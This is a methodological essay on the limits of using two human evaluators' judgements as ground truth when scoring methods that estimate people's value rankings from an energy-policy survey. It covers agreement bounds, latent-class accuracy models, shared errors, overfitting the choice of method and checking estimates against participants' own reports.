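Disagreement does limit how accurate the evaluators can have been. When they gave different answers about a pair, at most one of them was right. When they gave the same answer, either both were right or both were wrong. At best, then, they gave 2 × 122 + 147 = 391 correct answers out of 538, so their average accuracy on these pairs was at most

(1 + 0.4535) / 2 ≈ 73 per cent

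One evaluator could still have been right every time, but the other would then have been right only on the 122 pairs on which they agreed, or 45 per cent.

This argument assumes only that each pair of values has at most one correct answer, so it holds regardless of how evaluators make mistakes. If a participant has no ranking because she finds the values incomparable, all three answers are wrong and the limit still holds. The argument would fail if a researcher accepted both "equal" and "self-determination higher" as correct for someone who puts self-determination very slightly first.

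Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, so both evaluators could have been wrong about all 122 pairs they agreed on and all 147 others. Two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, but if they agree on everything, any level of accuracy is possible. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a system for checking judges on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. He recommends that researchers who derive correct answers from disagreeing experts also report how accurate those experts could have been. For the energy survey, that would mean reporting the 73 per cent next to the kappa.

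### What follows if the evaluators err independently

To get an estimate instead of a limit, one has to assume something about the errors. Suppose that both evaluators are right with the same probability p, that their errors are independent, and that a wrong evaluator is equally likely to pick either of the two wrong answers. They are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer half the time. Matching the observed agreement requires

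p² + (1 − p)²/2 = 0.4535

This equation has two solutions, about 0.62 and 0.05. A random guess among three answers is right a third of the time, so evaluators with an accuracy of 5 per cent would have to be misreading the participants systematically. We can reasonably rule that out, but not from the agreement figure alone. If accuracy is 0.62, both evaluators are right on 38 per cent of the pairs, so about 84 per cent of their agreed answers are correct (0.38/0.4535).

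If that were true, the agreed answers alone would be a fairly good criterion. But the kappa is evidence against the assumptions. Two equally accurate evaluators who spread their errors evenly would use the three answers at about the same rates as each other, and the low chance agreement implies that these two did not.

If the two evaluators may differ in accuracy, many more combinations of accuracies fit the same level of agreement. For example, an evaluator who is 80 per cent accurate and another who is about 50 per cent accurate would also agree on 45 per cent of the pairs. So the researcher can't tell from the agreement whether one evaluator was much better than the other, or which one it was.

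### When evaluators make the same mistake

The least plausible assumption in the calculation is that the evaluators' errors are independent. Both evaluators knew the survey and saw the same points and texts, so if Anke puts self-determination first, her sentence about saving money could easily mislead both.

A small amount of this has a large effect. Suppose that on some share of the pairs the text leads both evaluators to the same wrong answer, and that on the rest they err independently as before. The agreement is 45.35 per cent in every row of this table:

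| Pairs on which the text misleads both | Accuracy of each evaluator | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 84% |
| 5% | 55% | 71% |
| 10% | 48% | 56% |
| 15% | 39% | 40% |

If one pair in ten misleads both evaluators, nearly half of the agreed answers are wrong. Liscio and colleagues used only the agreed pairs in most of their later analysis, in order to reduce "the effect of individual biases". This removes errors that only one evaluator makes but keeps all the errors they share. (The next section takes up what this does to the methods' scores.)

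Very clear texts also make evaluators' answers depend on each other, but they do much less harm. If 10 per cent of the texts led both evaluators to the right answer, their accuracy would be 58 per cent, and 78 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be right. These figures are close to those in the first row.

Corrada-Emmanuel prints a small set of judgements that can be used to check the independent model. Two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, so they had the same three kinds of response as the survey's evaluators. One judge was the panel of researchers who had created the test, voting together, and the other was the language model GPT-4. A separate vote by human experts can serve as the standard for measuring the judges' accuracy.

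The panel and GPT-4 agreed on 14 of the 25 pairs, with a kappa of 0.31, which also counts as "fair". They used the answers at different rates too, since the panel called ten ties and GPT-4 only two. The independent model turns their agreement into an estimate of accuracy, and the experts' vote shows how far off it is:

| | Independent model | Experts' vote as criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the two judges | 72% | 52% |
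| Agreed answers that are right | 93% | 64% (9 of 14) |

Twenty-five pairs is a small sample, and some of the apparent errors may be the experts' own. Judging chatbot answers is also a different task from judging someone's values. Still, the result shows that two judges can agree about as well as the survey's evaluators did while being much less accurate than their agreement suggests.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

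Statisticians have developed better ways to estimate judges' accuracy without knowing the right answers. These methods, called latent-class models, treat the true answer as a hidden category that influences what every judge says. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published one in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they designed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

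A simple case shows how agreement between judges can be used to estimate their accuracy. Suppose three judges say which of two values each participant puts first, and ties are not allowed. Each judge's accuracy is the same whichever value is really first, and the judges' errors are independent. Judge A agrees with B on 66 per cent of participants and with C on 66 per cent, while B and C agree on only 58 per cent. This suggests that A is the most accurate of the three.

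To find out how good A is, let d = 2p − 1 for each judge, so that d is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + d₁d₂)/2. The three agreement rates therefore give

- d_A × d_B = 0.32
- d_A × d_C = 0.32
- d_B × d_C = 0.16

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d_A² = 0.64. If A does better than chance, d_A is 0.8, so A is right 90 per cent of the time, and B and C are each right 70 per cent of the time.

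Two judges have only one agreement rate between them, and many pairs of accuracies fit it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example in which two judges agree 62 per cent of the time. Their accuracies could be 90 and 65 per cent, or 80 and 70. Each combination of answers would occur at the same rate in both cases, so collecting more judgements from the same two judges would not show which pair is correct.

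Dawid and Skene's full model allows a judge to be better at recognising some answers than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual two-step calculation. The first step starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority answer, and estimates how often each judge gives each answer when a particular answer is true. The second step uses these rates to estimate the probability of each possible truth for every case. Both steps are repeated until the estimates settle. If judges with accuracies of 60, 60 and 80 per cent choose between two equally common answers, and the best judge disagrees with the other two, the calculation gives the best judge's answer a probability of 64 per cent, whereas a majority vote would pick the other answer.

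Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough to estimate the judges' accuracy if they judge two groups of people. They were writing about medical tests, so their groups were populations with different rates of a disease. In the energy survey, the groups could be villagers and townspeople, if a larger share of villagers than townspeople put self-determination first.

Whether a design can work depends partly on whether the answers supply at least as many separate frequencies as there are unknowns. The unknowns are each judge's error rates and the share of people in each group for whom each answer is true:

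| Design | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one group | 3 frequencies, 5 unknowns | 8 frequencies, 14 unknowns |
| Two judges, two groups | 6 frequencies, 6 unknowns | 16 frequencies, 16 unknowns |
| Three judges, one group | 7 frequencies, 7 unknowns | 26 frequencies, 20 unknowns |

The survey had two judges, three possible answers and no division into groups, which gives far too few frequencies to estimate the judges' accuracy. Splitting the participants into two groups would supply just enough but, as Hanada and Futami point out for the case of two answers, leave none over to test the model's assumptions. A third judge would leave some over, but the 269 shared pairs would then be spread over 27 combinations of answers, an average of about ten each. Such three-way frequencies are hard to estimate from few judgements, according to *Crowdsourcing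 via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021).

The two-group design also requires the evaluators to make errors at the same rates in both groups. This would fail if they understood townspeople better, or if villagers wrote shorter texts. It would also fail if the participants were split by how many points they gave to "residents do it themselves". More of that option's supporters probably do put self-determination first, but the evaluators saw the points and would be more inclined to answer "self-determination" for supporters, whether or not it was true. Even with suitable groups, the estimates become unstable if the groups' rankings are too similar or the evaluators do little better than chance.

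### Why the survey's evaluators don't fit these models

Adding more groups or judges doesn't remove the main assumption, which is that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study, explains this assumption for diagnostic tests. If we already know whether an animal is infected, one test's result shouldn't change what we expect from the other.

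If we knew that Anke puts self-determination first, and then learned that one of the survey's evaluators had answered "cost-effectiveness", we would suspect that Anke's text was misleading and expect the other evaluator to make the same mistake. Medical researchers face this problem when two tests work in similar ways. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, does not assume that two antibody tests are independent, because both measure the same biological process. Independence is similarly doubtful for two evaluators who have similar knowledge and read the same few lines.

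Ignoring shared errors can bias the estimates of accuracy, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. The bias would probably make the survey's evaluators look too accurate, since the model would treat shared mistakes as evidence that both were right. Researchers can add terms for shared errors, as the sheep and goat study did, but each term adds another unknown, and the results then also depend on which terms they choose. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* describes this dependence on the chosen model as the key caveat of the approach.

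Outside information is more useful. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to only two judges, both language models that sorted comments in computer code. The study started the calculation from 400 human labels and built in an expectation that the judges would usually be right. This information, which the judges' answers could not have supplied, made the estimates possible. In the energy survey, some participants' own rankings would take the place of the 400 labels. Shared mistakes would also be less likely if the evaluators had different backgrounds and different material, for example if one read the texts and another only heard an interview.

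### What disagreement can reveal

The calculations so far treat every disagreement as an error by at least one evaluator. Some researchers who work with labelled text object to this default. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that people often label the same text differently because it allows several reasonable readings, and that researchers should keep this variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile argued in 2023 for keeping each person's label instead of reducing all the labels to one supposed truth. Liscio and colleagues cite both papers when they mention the debate over how to tell noise from a minority view.

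The argument is most convincing when people report their own reactions. Someone who finds a joke offensive hasn't made a mistake just because most people don't. The survey's evaluators instead had to say what somebody else puts first, so two opposite answers about Anke can't both be right. But her sentence, "It's cheaper if people arrange it themselves, and no money gets wasted", supports two readings. An evaluator who stresses "cheaper" may answer "cost-effectiveness", and one who stresses "arrange it themselves" may answer "self-determination". The researcher can then learn from their disagreement that Anke's text doesn't settle the question, which is worth recording even if she knows the answer.

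She may also have no definite ranking. The agreement figure can't exclude this, because the equation that gave an accuracy of 62 per cent also works without any correct answers. The 62 per cent could instead be the share of informed readers who give the most popular answer for each pair. If 19 per cent gave each of the other two answers, two readers picked at random would again agree 45 per cent of the time, whether or not the participants had rankings.

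A researcher can look for signs of why evaluators disagree. If evaluators often change their answers when they judge the same pairs a month later, carelessness or close calls explain part of the disagreement. If most disagreements are between "equal" and a definite ranking, the evaluators may need a clearer rule for when to call two values equal. If they disagree much less once the researcher tells them whether to judge what Anke would choose or what she would endorse on reflection, they had been answering different questions. If they still disagree after a long interview with her, it becomes more likely that she has no settled ranking.

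Two evaluators per pair of answers are too few to show how divided readers are. If informed readers split evenly between the two answers, two evaluators will agree half the time, and the pair will wrongly look settled. Ten evaluators would all agree on such a pair only once in 512 times. Collecting ten judgements for every pair would be expensive, but a researcher could do it for fifty pairs and count how many that looked settled with two evaluators still do with ten.

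## What a method's match with evaluators measures

Liscio and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a pair of values the same way as the evaluators did. They compared the methods with each evaluator separately, then with the 122 answers on which both evaluators agreed:

| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-based (C) | 23% | 29.4% | 27% |
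| Motivations against each other (MO) | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Motivations as tie-breakers (TB) | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| Motivations over choices (MC) | 55% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| Motivation-based (M) | 60% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| Combined | 63% | 50.9% | 71.3% |

The combined method matched the evaluators' agreed answers 87 times and method C matched them 33 times, which gives the paper's reported ratio of 2.64. The ratio would be 2.7 using only the first evaluator's answers and 1.7 using only the second's.

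The authors conclude that combining choices and motivations brings a method closer to human judgement than choices alone. The scores support this, but nearly all of the gain comes from the motivations. Method M does not use the points and still matches 84 of the 122 answers, three fewer than the combined method. Chance could easily produce a lead of three. Even if the two methods differed in success on only three pairs and the combined method succeeded on all three, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in four, as often as three coin tosses land the same way. The authors call the combined results "slightly better" and ask for further experiments.

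Random guessing among the three possible answers would match a third of the time, so method C did no better than guessing. But many of its misses were ties, not opposite rankings. Method TB changes C's ranking only where C has a tie, and it matched 21 more answers than C. So on at least 21 of the 122 pairs, C ranked two values equally when both evaluators put the same one first.

### Why the ratio fell from 3.31 to 2.64

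In the 2022 paper, Siebert and colleagues gave the ratio as 3.31. They reported the same 1,047 comparisons and 122 agreed answers, so the difference must come from the methods' rankings.

In one known change, the cell of the value-option matrix that links cooperation to large-scale generation went from 1 to 0. Cooperation then loses all the points a participant gave to that option, 15 on average, which can change the results of every method except M. The ratio is also sensitive to changes in its smaller number. If C had matched 26 answers instead of 33, and the combined method 86 instead of 87, the ratio would have been 3.31.

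The cell may not fully explain the difference between the two versions. Under the combined method, self-determination ranks last on average in the 2022 paper but third in the journal version, ahead of leadership. The cell concerns only cooperation, so it could reverse the order of self-determination and leadership only indirectly. Method MC alone shows the same reversal, so the cause can't just be how the steps were joined.

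The order of the steps used in 2022 is also uncertain. Both papers give it as MO, MC, TB, but the 2022 paper contradicts this when it justifies the order with the words "we start with MC". Liscio and colleagues deposited the code for the five methods in December 2023, so anyone who also has the evaluators' answers could run it with both matrices and both orders. The main result fell by a fifth even though the participants and evaluators stayed the same.

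### From "similar" to "better"

Both abstracts claim an improvement in "the estimation of an individual's value preferences" but do not mention the evaluators. In the introductions, the same claim directly follows a sentence about how far the estimates "concur with those of human evaluators". The conclusions add, in brackets, that the improvement means greater similarity to the evaluators' estimates.

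Someone who reads only the abstract will think that the estimates became more accurate. The experiment supports a narrower statement: on pairs where the methods differed, most of the methods that used the motivations matched two informed readers more often than the method that used only the points. (MO uses the motivations too, and did slightly worse than C.)

### Evaluators and methods read the same text

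Bauke, another hypothetical resident, gives 60 points to "the municipality takes the lead" and 40 to "the market decides". His only written motivation is for the first option, "As long as they keep the turbines out of the open fields." Method C gives leadership 100 points and landscape 60, so it ranks leadership higher. Method M counts one mention of landscape and none of leadership, so it ranks landscape higher.

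An evaluator who reads Bauke's sentence will probably answer "landscape", which matches method M's answer. If Bauke does put landscape first, the evaluator and the method are both right. But if he left leadership out because the option's title already mentions it, both are wrong, and the match still counts in the method's favour.

Method C's mistakes come from the points or the matrix. An evaluator who relies on the text won't make the same mistakes, so shared mistakes don't raise Method C's match with evaluators. The comparison therefore favours methods that use the text, whether or not the text is the better evidence.

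The evaluators also saw the points and could have answered in line with them. They mostly didn't, which is some evidence that informed readers find a written reason more revealing than a number of points. They may be right, but their answers can't confirm it.

To find out how much the shared material matters, a researcher could show some evaluators only the points and others only the texts. If method C scores higher with the first group and method M with the second, the scores mainly reflect what the evaluators saw. The researcher could also give half of each participant's texts to the method and the other half to the evaluators. This would often be possible, since participants who wrote anything wrote 3.7 motivations on average. A single misleading remark would then no longer produce a match by itself, though a participant who wrote everything to please the council would still mislead both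 the method and the evaluators.

### Which pairs counted

The evaluators judged pairs on which the methods diverged, which saves effort when comparing methods but exaggerates how much they differ overall. Suppose that C and the combined method give the same answer on 60 per cent of all pairs, and that evaluators would agree with that answer 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the reported scores, 27 per cent for C and 71.3 per cent for the combined method, hold on the remaining pairs. Over all pairs, the combined method would then match 71 per cent of the evaluators' answers and C 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.3. A researcher could replace the invented figures of 60 and 70 per cent with real ones by having the evaluators also judge a random sample of all pairs.

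The agreed answers also cover only pairs that both evaluators felt able to judge and judged the same way. A program used in a real consultation would have to rank values for everyone, including people whose answers left the evaluators unsure.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how the methods did on the other 522 answers, which come from disputed pairs and from pairs that only one evaluator ranked. Even the best method, the combined one, matched only 48 to 53 per cent of these, depending on how many answers each evaluator gave. Method C matched 24 to 27 per cent. The combined method still leads by about two to one, so its lead doesn't depend on excluding the difficult cases.

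The "I do not know" answers could be useful too. If a method gives definite rankings for most pairs the evaluators couldn't judge, the researcher should ask what those rankings are based on. For some purposes, a method that can answer "not enough information" would be better than one that always ranks the pair.

### A weak opponent

Method C ranks cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, and four of the ten possible pairs of values include cost-effectiveness. On those pairs, C's score depends on how often the evaluators also put cost-effectiveness first, so it is very weak evidence of what one can learn from people's points.

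MC often corrects this by taking points away from cost when a participant gives a different reason. MC and the combined method therefore improve on C partly by repairing the matrix, and a better starting matrix might have made that repair unnecessary.

A simple alternative would be to divide each value's score by the number of options it is relevant to. For the participant in the first worked example, who divided the points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20), leadership and cooperation would then each score 20, cost 16.7, landscape 14 and self-determination 10, so cost would drop from first to third. This version also has faults, since one option with many points can raise the score of a value that is relevant to few other options. But it uses only the points and the same matrix, and it doesn't give everyone the same first choice.

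Liscio and colleagues suggest other ways to fill in the initial matrix, such as asking participants for a rough estimate of their own values or using the results of an earlier consultation. They recommend studying how well the methods work with different starting points. In the meantime, a researcher could report the scores separately for pairs with and without cost. If C does much better on the pairs without it, the matrix accounts for much of C's poor result.

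### Choosing the order of the steps by the score

Liscio and colleagues chose to run MO before MC because that order gave better results. An appendix to the journal version shows that these results were matches with the same two evaluators, on the same answers that the authors then used to report the method's score:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO, MC, TB (chosen) | 63% | 50.9% | 71.3% |
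| MC, MO, TB | 62.3% | 48.6% | 68% |
| Method M, for comparison | 60% | 50.5% | 68.9% |

When researchers pick the better of two versions and report its score on the same answers they used to pick it, the score tends to be too high, because the version they picked may have done better on those answers by chance. The difference here is only four of the 122 agreed answers, which hardly affects the comparison with method C but does affect the one with method M. With the other order, the combined method would have matched 83 of the agreed answers, one fewer than M. It would still have matched the first evaluator more often than M did, but the second less often. So the finding that points add something to the texts depends partly on a choice of order made after seeing the results.

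They could have avoided this by using half of the participants to choose the order and the other half to score the method. The split should be by participant because pairs from the same person share the same text.

The scores are also imprecise because there are only 122 answers. A score of 71 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and a score near 50 per cent has one of about 9. These margins assume that every answer is independent, but the evaluators judged up to four pairs per participant. If there were four answers for each participant, and a method's successes with the same participant had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be √(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4 times as wide, or about 11 points instead of 8.

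The gap of 54 matches between the combined method and C is too large for chance to explain, even with the wider margin of error. Collecting more answers of the same kind would narrow that margin but wouldn't correct a bias the evaluators share. If both tend to trust the text too much, ten thousand answers would precisely measure how well each method agrees with people who have that tendency.

### How the worse method can win

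An invented example shows how wrong this kind of score can be. Suppose we compare two methods, one based on choices and one on motivations, only on pairs where they give opposite answers, leaving out ties. The participant's true preference matches the choice-based method on 60 per cent of these pairs, but each evaluator agrees with the motivation-based method 80 per cent of the time, whatever the true preference is.

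The choice-based method is then right 60 per cent of the time and the motivation-based method 40 per cent. When both are scored against one evaluator, the motivation-based method gets 80 per cent and the choice-based method gets 20 per cent.

Keeping only the answers on which the evaluators agree makes this worse. If two evaluators judge independently and each sides with the motivations on 80 per cent of the pairs, both side with the motivations on 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both side with the choices on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68 per cent of the pairs, and the motivation-based method matches their answer on 94 per cent of those (64/68).

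| | Actual accuracy | Match with one evaluator | Match with agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-based method | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| Motivation-based method | 40% | 80% | 94% |

The answers the evaluators agree on are right only 41 per cent of the time, while each evaluator alone is right on 44 per cent of the pairs, so agreement doesn't give a cleaner criterion. Dropping the disagreements removed most of the cases in which one evaluator had sided with the choices, and the choices were usually right.

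In this example nothing about the individual pair influences either evaluator, so Cohen's kappa would be zero, which should warn the researcher. But a small change removes the warning. Suppose half of the texts are so emphatic that both evaluators always side with them, and each evaluator sides with the other half 60 per cent of the time. The average is still 80 per cent, but kappa rises to 0.25, about the level in the survey, and the motivation-based method matches 89 per cent of the agreed answers. The method is still right only 40 per cent of the time, provided emphatic texts are no more truthful than the others.

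When two methods conflict like this, the winner is the one whose evidence the evaluators side with more often. That result can be right even if the evaluators are poor judges of individuals, and wrong even if they have some skill. Suppose the motivations are right in 40 per cent of the pairs, and the evaluators side with the motivations in 90 per cent of those pairs and 60 per cent of the rest. The evaluators then recognise something real in the texts, but they still side with the motivations in 72 per cent of all pairs, so the less accurate method wins.

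The survey doesn't show that its evaluators behaved this way, and they may have been right to trust the texts. To find out, a researcher needs to know how often the participants' own preferences agree with the choices on pairs where the methods conflict, which the evaluators' answers can't show.

### The winning method becomes the next target

The evaluators' answers also influenced the journal version's second experiment, though the evaluators took no part in it. The researchers trained a language model to label the values in motivations, so that people would have to label only some of the texts. To choose whose texts people should label first, they picked the participants for whom methods C and M gave the most different rankings. They compared this strategy with picking participants at random and with picking the texts about which the model was least certain.

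Each approach started with labels for 10 per cent of the data and added about 5 per cent at a time. The strategy is meant for a system that asks participants whether it has understood their texts correctly, but in the experiment the researchers looked up the annotators' labels instead of asking participants.

To compare the approaches, the researchers needed a target ranking for each participant. They produced these targets by applying the combined method to labels from a model trained on all the data. They chose that method because it had matched the evaluators best. They measured how far each approach's rankings were from the targets using the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for every pair of values that two rankings put in opposite order and 1 for every pair that only one of them ties. For five values, the distance runs from 0 to 20.

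The three approaches didn't differ significantly. The paper's measure of "value preferences estimation performance" is how close an approach comes to what the combined method would produce. If the combined method is wrong about Bauke, an approach that reproduces its mistake has a distance of zero, and one that finds his real ranking does worse. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the approaches brought the estimates closer to what participants value.

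The choice of target matters more than the model's labelling mistakes. Replacing the annotators' labels with the model's moved the combined method's rankings by an average distance of 1.88. For the same participants, the rankings from methods C and M were 8 apart on average, equivalent to putting four of the ten pairs in opposite order.

The paper suggests that how well values are estimated depends most on correct labelling. This result was almost inevitable in this experiment, because the same method produced both the estimates and the target by turning labels into rankings.

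### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A method can match evaluators more often by ranking more participants' values correctly or by repeating more of the evaluators' mistakes. Early improvements will often make the method more accurate. For example, correcting a matrix that puts cost first for everybody probably makes the estimates both more accurate and closer to the evaluators'. But a method that ranked every participant's values correctly would match the evaluators only as often as they were right, so a higher score would require repeating some of their mistakes.

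In the energy survey, that point could be low. The evaluators' average accuracy was at most 73 per cent on the pairs they both ranked, so a perfect method could match at most 73 per cent of their answers on those pairs. Where the evaluators agreed, a perfect method would match only their correct answers. If the text misled both evaluators on one pair in ten, and their other errors were independent, 56 per cent of the agreed answers would be correct. The combined method, which matched 71 per cent, would then appear to beat a perfect one.

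The survey did little to optimize for a match with evaluators. It compared five methods and two orders, and didn't train anything on the evaluators' answers. A team that trained a model on thousands of such answers would optimize for the match much more, and the model would learn whatever helped predict those answers, including the evaluators' habits. The team could check for this by holding out a few evaluators who had seen different material, such as a recorded interview. If the model kept getting better at predicting the original evaluators' answers but not the held-out evaluators' answers, it would probably be learning how the original evaluators read.

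### Plausible rankings and faithful ones

A distinction from research on explaining AI systems applies here. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, that explains a model's decision after the model has made it. Its explanations will sound convincing, but nothing ensures that they describe how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people may rely on it.

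A match with evaluators similarly measures how plausible a ranking is to informed readers, while the ranking's faithfulness depends on the participant. The parallel isn't exact, since researchers can inspect a model's computation, whereas Bauke may never have formed a ranking of leadership and landscape. But in both cases, asking more people whether the result seems right only gives a better measure of plausibility.

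Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o rated the plausibility of language models' explanations on aspects such as clarity and sufficiency, and a separate test measured faithfulness by intervening inside the models. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated, and larger models generally wrote better explanations. The paper urges caution because its sample was small, and its plausibility ratings came from a model, not from people.

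If this held for value estimation, the method with the most plausible rankings would usually be the most accurate. But more capable models may simply be better at both. Methods C and M differ in the evidence they use, not in general ability, and the evaluators could be mistaken about that evidence.

### What a match is good for

Comparing methods with evaluators is still a reasonable first step. It is inexpensive and doesn't take up participants' time with a program that may not work. It would quickly expose a sign error, or a method that ranks values the same way for everyone. If informed readers can't see how a ranking relates to a person's answers, the developers should find out why before showing it to that person.

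A first step like this should be used to remove clear failures, not to choose the best method. In the invented example above, a researcher who kept only the top method would have discarded the better one. For the energy survey, it would make sense to keep the combined method, method M and an improved version of C, and compare them later using other evidence. Keeping at least one method that relies mainly on the points is a safeguard in case the evaluators trusted the texts too much.

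Plausibility also matters in itself when a method is used to give participants feedback, which is one use Liscio and colleagues had in mind. In a short paper on combining human and machine intelligence, Liscio (2023) argues that people need guidance to become aware of their value preferences and how these change with context. For that purpose, a ranking doesn't have to be right at first. If the program ranks landscape above leadership for Bauke, he can see that this comes from his remark about the turbines, and accept it or object. He could do much less with a ranking that had no visible connection to what he wrote.

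But a convincing mistake is harder to notice than an obvious one. Bauke would reject a claim that he cares most about the market, but he might accept "landscape" because he did write that sentence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that plausibility reflects the explainer's wish to persuade, and that pursuing it is "an ethical issue". If developers choose a program because its rankings seem right to readers, it may be good at getting participants to agree with it, which is different from helping them find out what they think.

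The program could instead show Bauke that his points favour leadership and his text favours landscape, and let him say which matters more. Siebert and colleagues say one benefit of their system is that it can reveal such inconsistencies between a person's choices and motivations. This approach requires a correct reading of his text and a sensible matrix, but the developers wouldn't first have to decide whether the points or the text should take priority.

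## Checking the estimates with the participants themselves

Bauke gave most of his points to "the municipality takes the lead" and then wrote about turbines in open fields. A researcher who wants to know whether he puts landscape above leadership can ask him. The order of the checks matters, because seeing an estimate of his ranking will influence any answer Bauke gives afterwards.

### Ask before showing anything

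The researcher first asks participants the question the evaluators were given: "In decisions about your municipality's energy, which of these two values do you put first?" A participant such as Bauke should be able to answer that the two values rank equally, that he can't compare them, or that he has never thought about the question.

Some pairs should be chosen at random from all ten, not only from those on which the methods conflict. The sample should also include some of the 500 participants who wrote nothing. If 200 people each answer one pair, a match rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

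The timing of the ranking can influence the answers. If Bauke ranks the values right before the survey, he may write about the one he ranked first. If he ranks them right after, he may try to be consistent with what he wrote. The researcher can put the ranking first for half of the participants and last for the others, then compare the groups.

This check shows how often a method's ranking matches what participants say about themselves, when the estimate and the answer come from the same person. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2023) used both estimates and self-reports, but from different people. They estimated value profiles for Reddit users by counting how often each of ten values appeared in a user's comments, much as the motivation-based method does. They then tested whether users with dissimilar profiles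 disagreed more often, as they should if the profiles were informative. In 6 of 100 tests, the data were at least three times as likely if dissimilar users disagreed more often as if profiles made no difference. Most tests favoured no difference.

Van der Meer and colleagues then had 26 other people fill in a values questionnaire and say whether they agreed with 22 of the Reddit posts. They compared the readers' self-reported profiles with the writers' estimated ones, and most of the results were inconclusive. They never compared a writer's estimated profile with that writer's own answers, so the study can't show how accurate the profiles were. The researchers hope future data will combine texts and self-reports from the same users.

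### A month of chats and a questionnaire

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did collect both from the same people. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities among them, through their own networks. For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a good friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. The average participant sent 159 messages and chatted for more than three hours in total.

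Participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and participants rated their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same items for each participant, based on their chats.

The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random answers from both would match exactly 16.7 per cent of the time and come within one point 44.4 per cent of the time. The results for each value were:

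| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Reliability of participants' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Conformity (not upsetting others) | 30.2% | 57.1% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Equality and justice | 27.0% | 57.1% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Caring for one's group | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
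| Hedonism | 27.0% | 65.1% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Self-direction in action | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Personal security | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Protecting nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Dependability | 38.1% | 79.4% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Power over people | 23.8% | 55.6% | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tolerance | 31.7% | 76.2% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Conformity to rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
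| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Face (public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 |

(The percentages fit 63 pairs of answers per value, or three from each of 21 people, so the table may include one person more than the 20 the paper describes.)

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It averages 0.25 over the 19 values, so the model distinguished these people from one another only modestly. Percentages alone can mislead, as the bottom row shows. The model was usually within a point on self-direction in thought, but kappa for that value was almost zero, which can happen when nearly everyone gives a value a similar rating.

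That row also shows a weakness in the criterion. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who rate one of a value's three items highly also rate the other two highly. The participants' own three answers were barely correlated, with an alpha of 0.18, so even a perfect reader of the chats would have struggled to match them. The model's answers had a median reliability of 0.78, against 0.72 for the participants. Higher reliability doesn't make the model's answers more accurate, because a model can misread someone in the same way on all three items.

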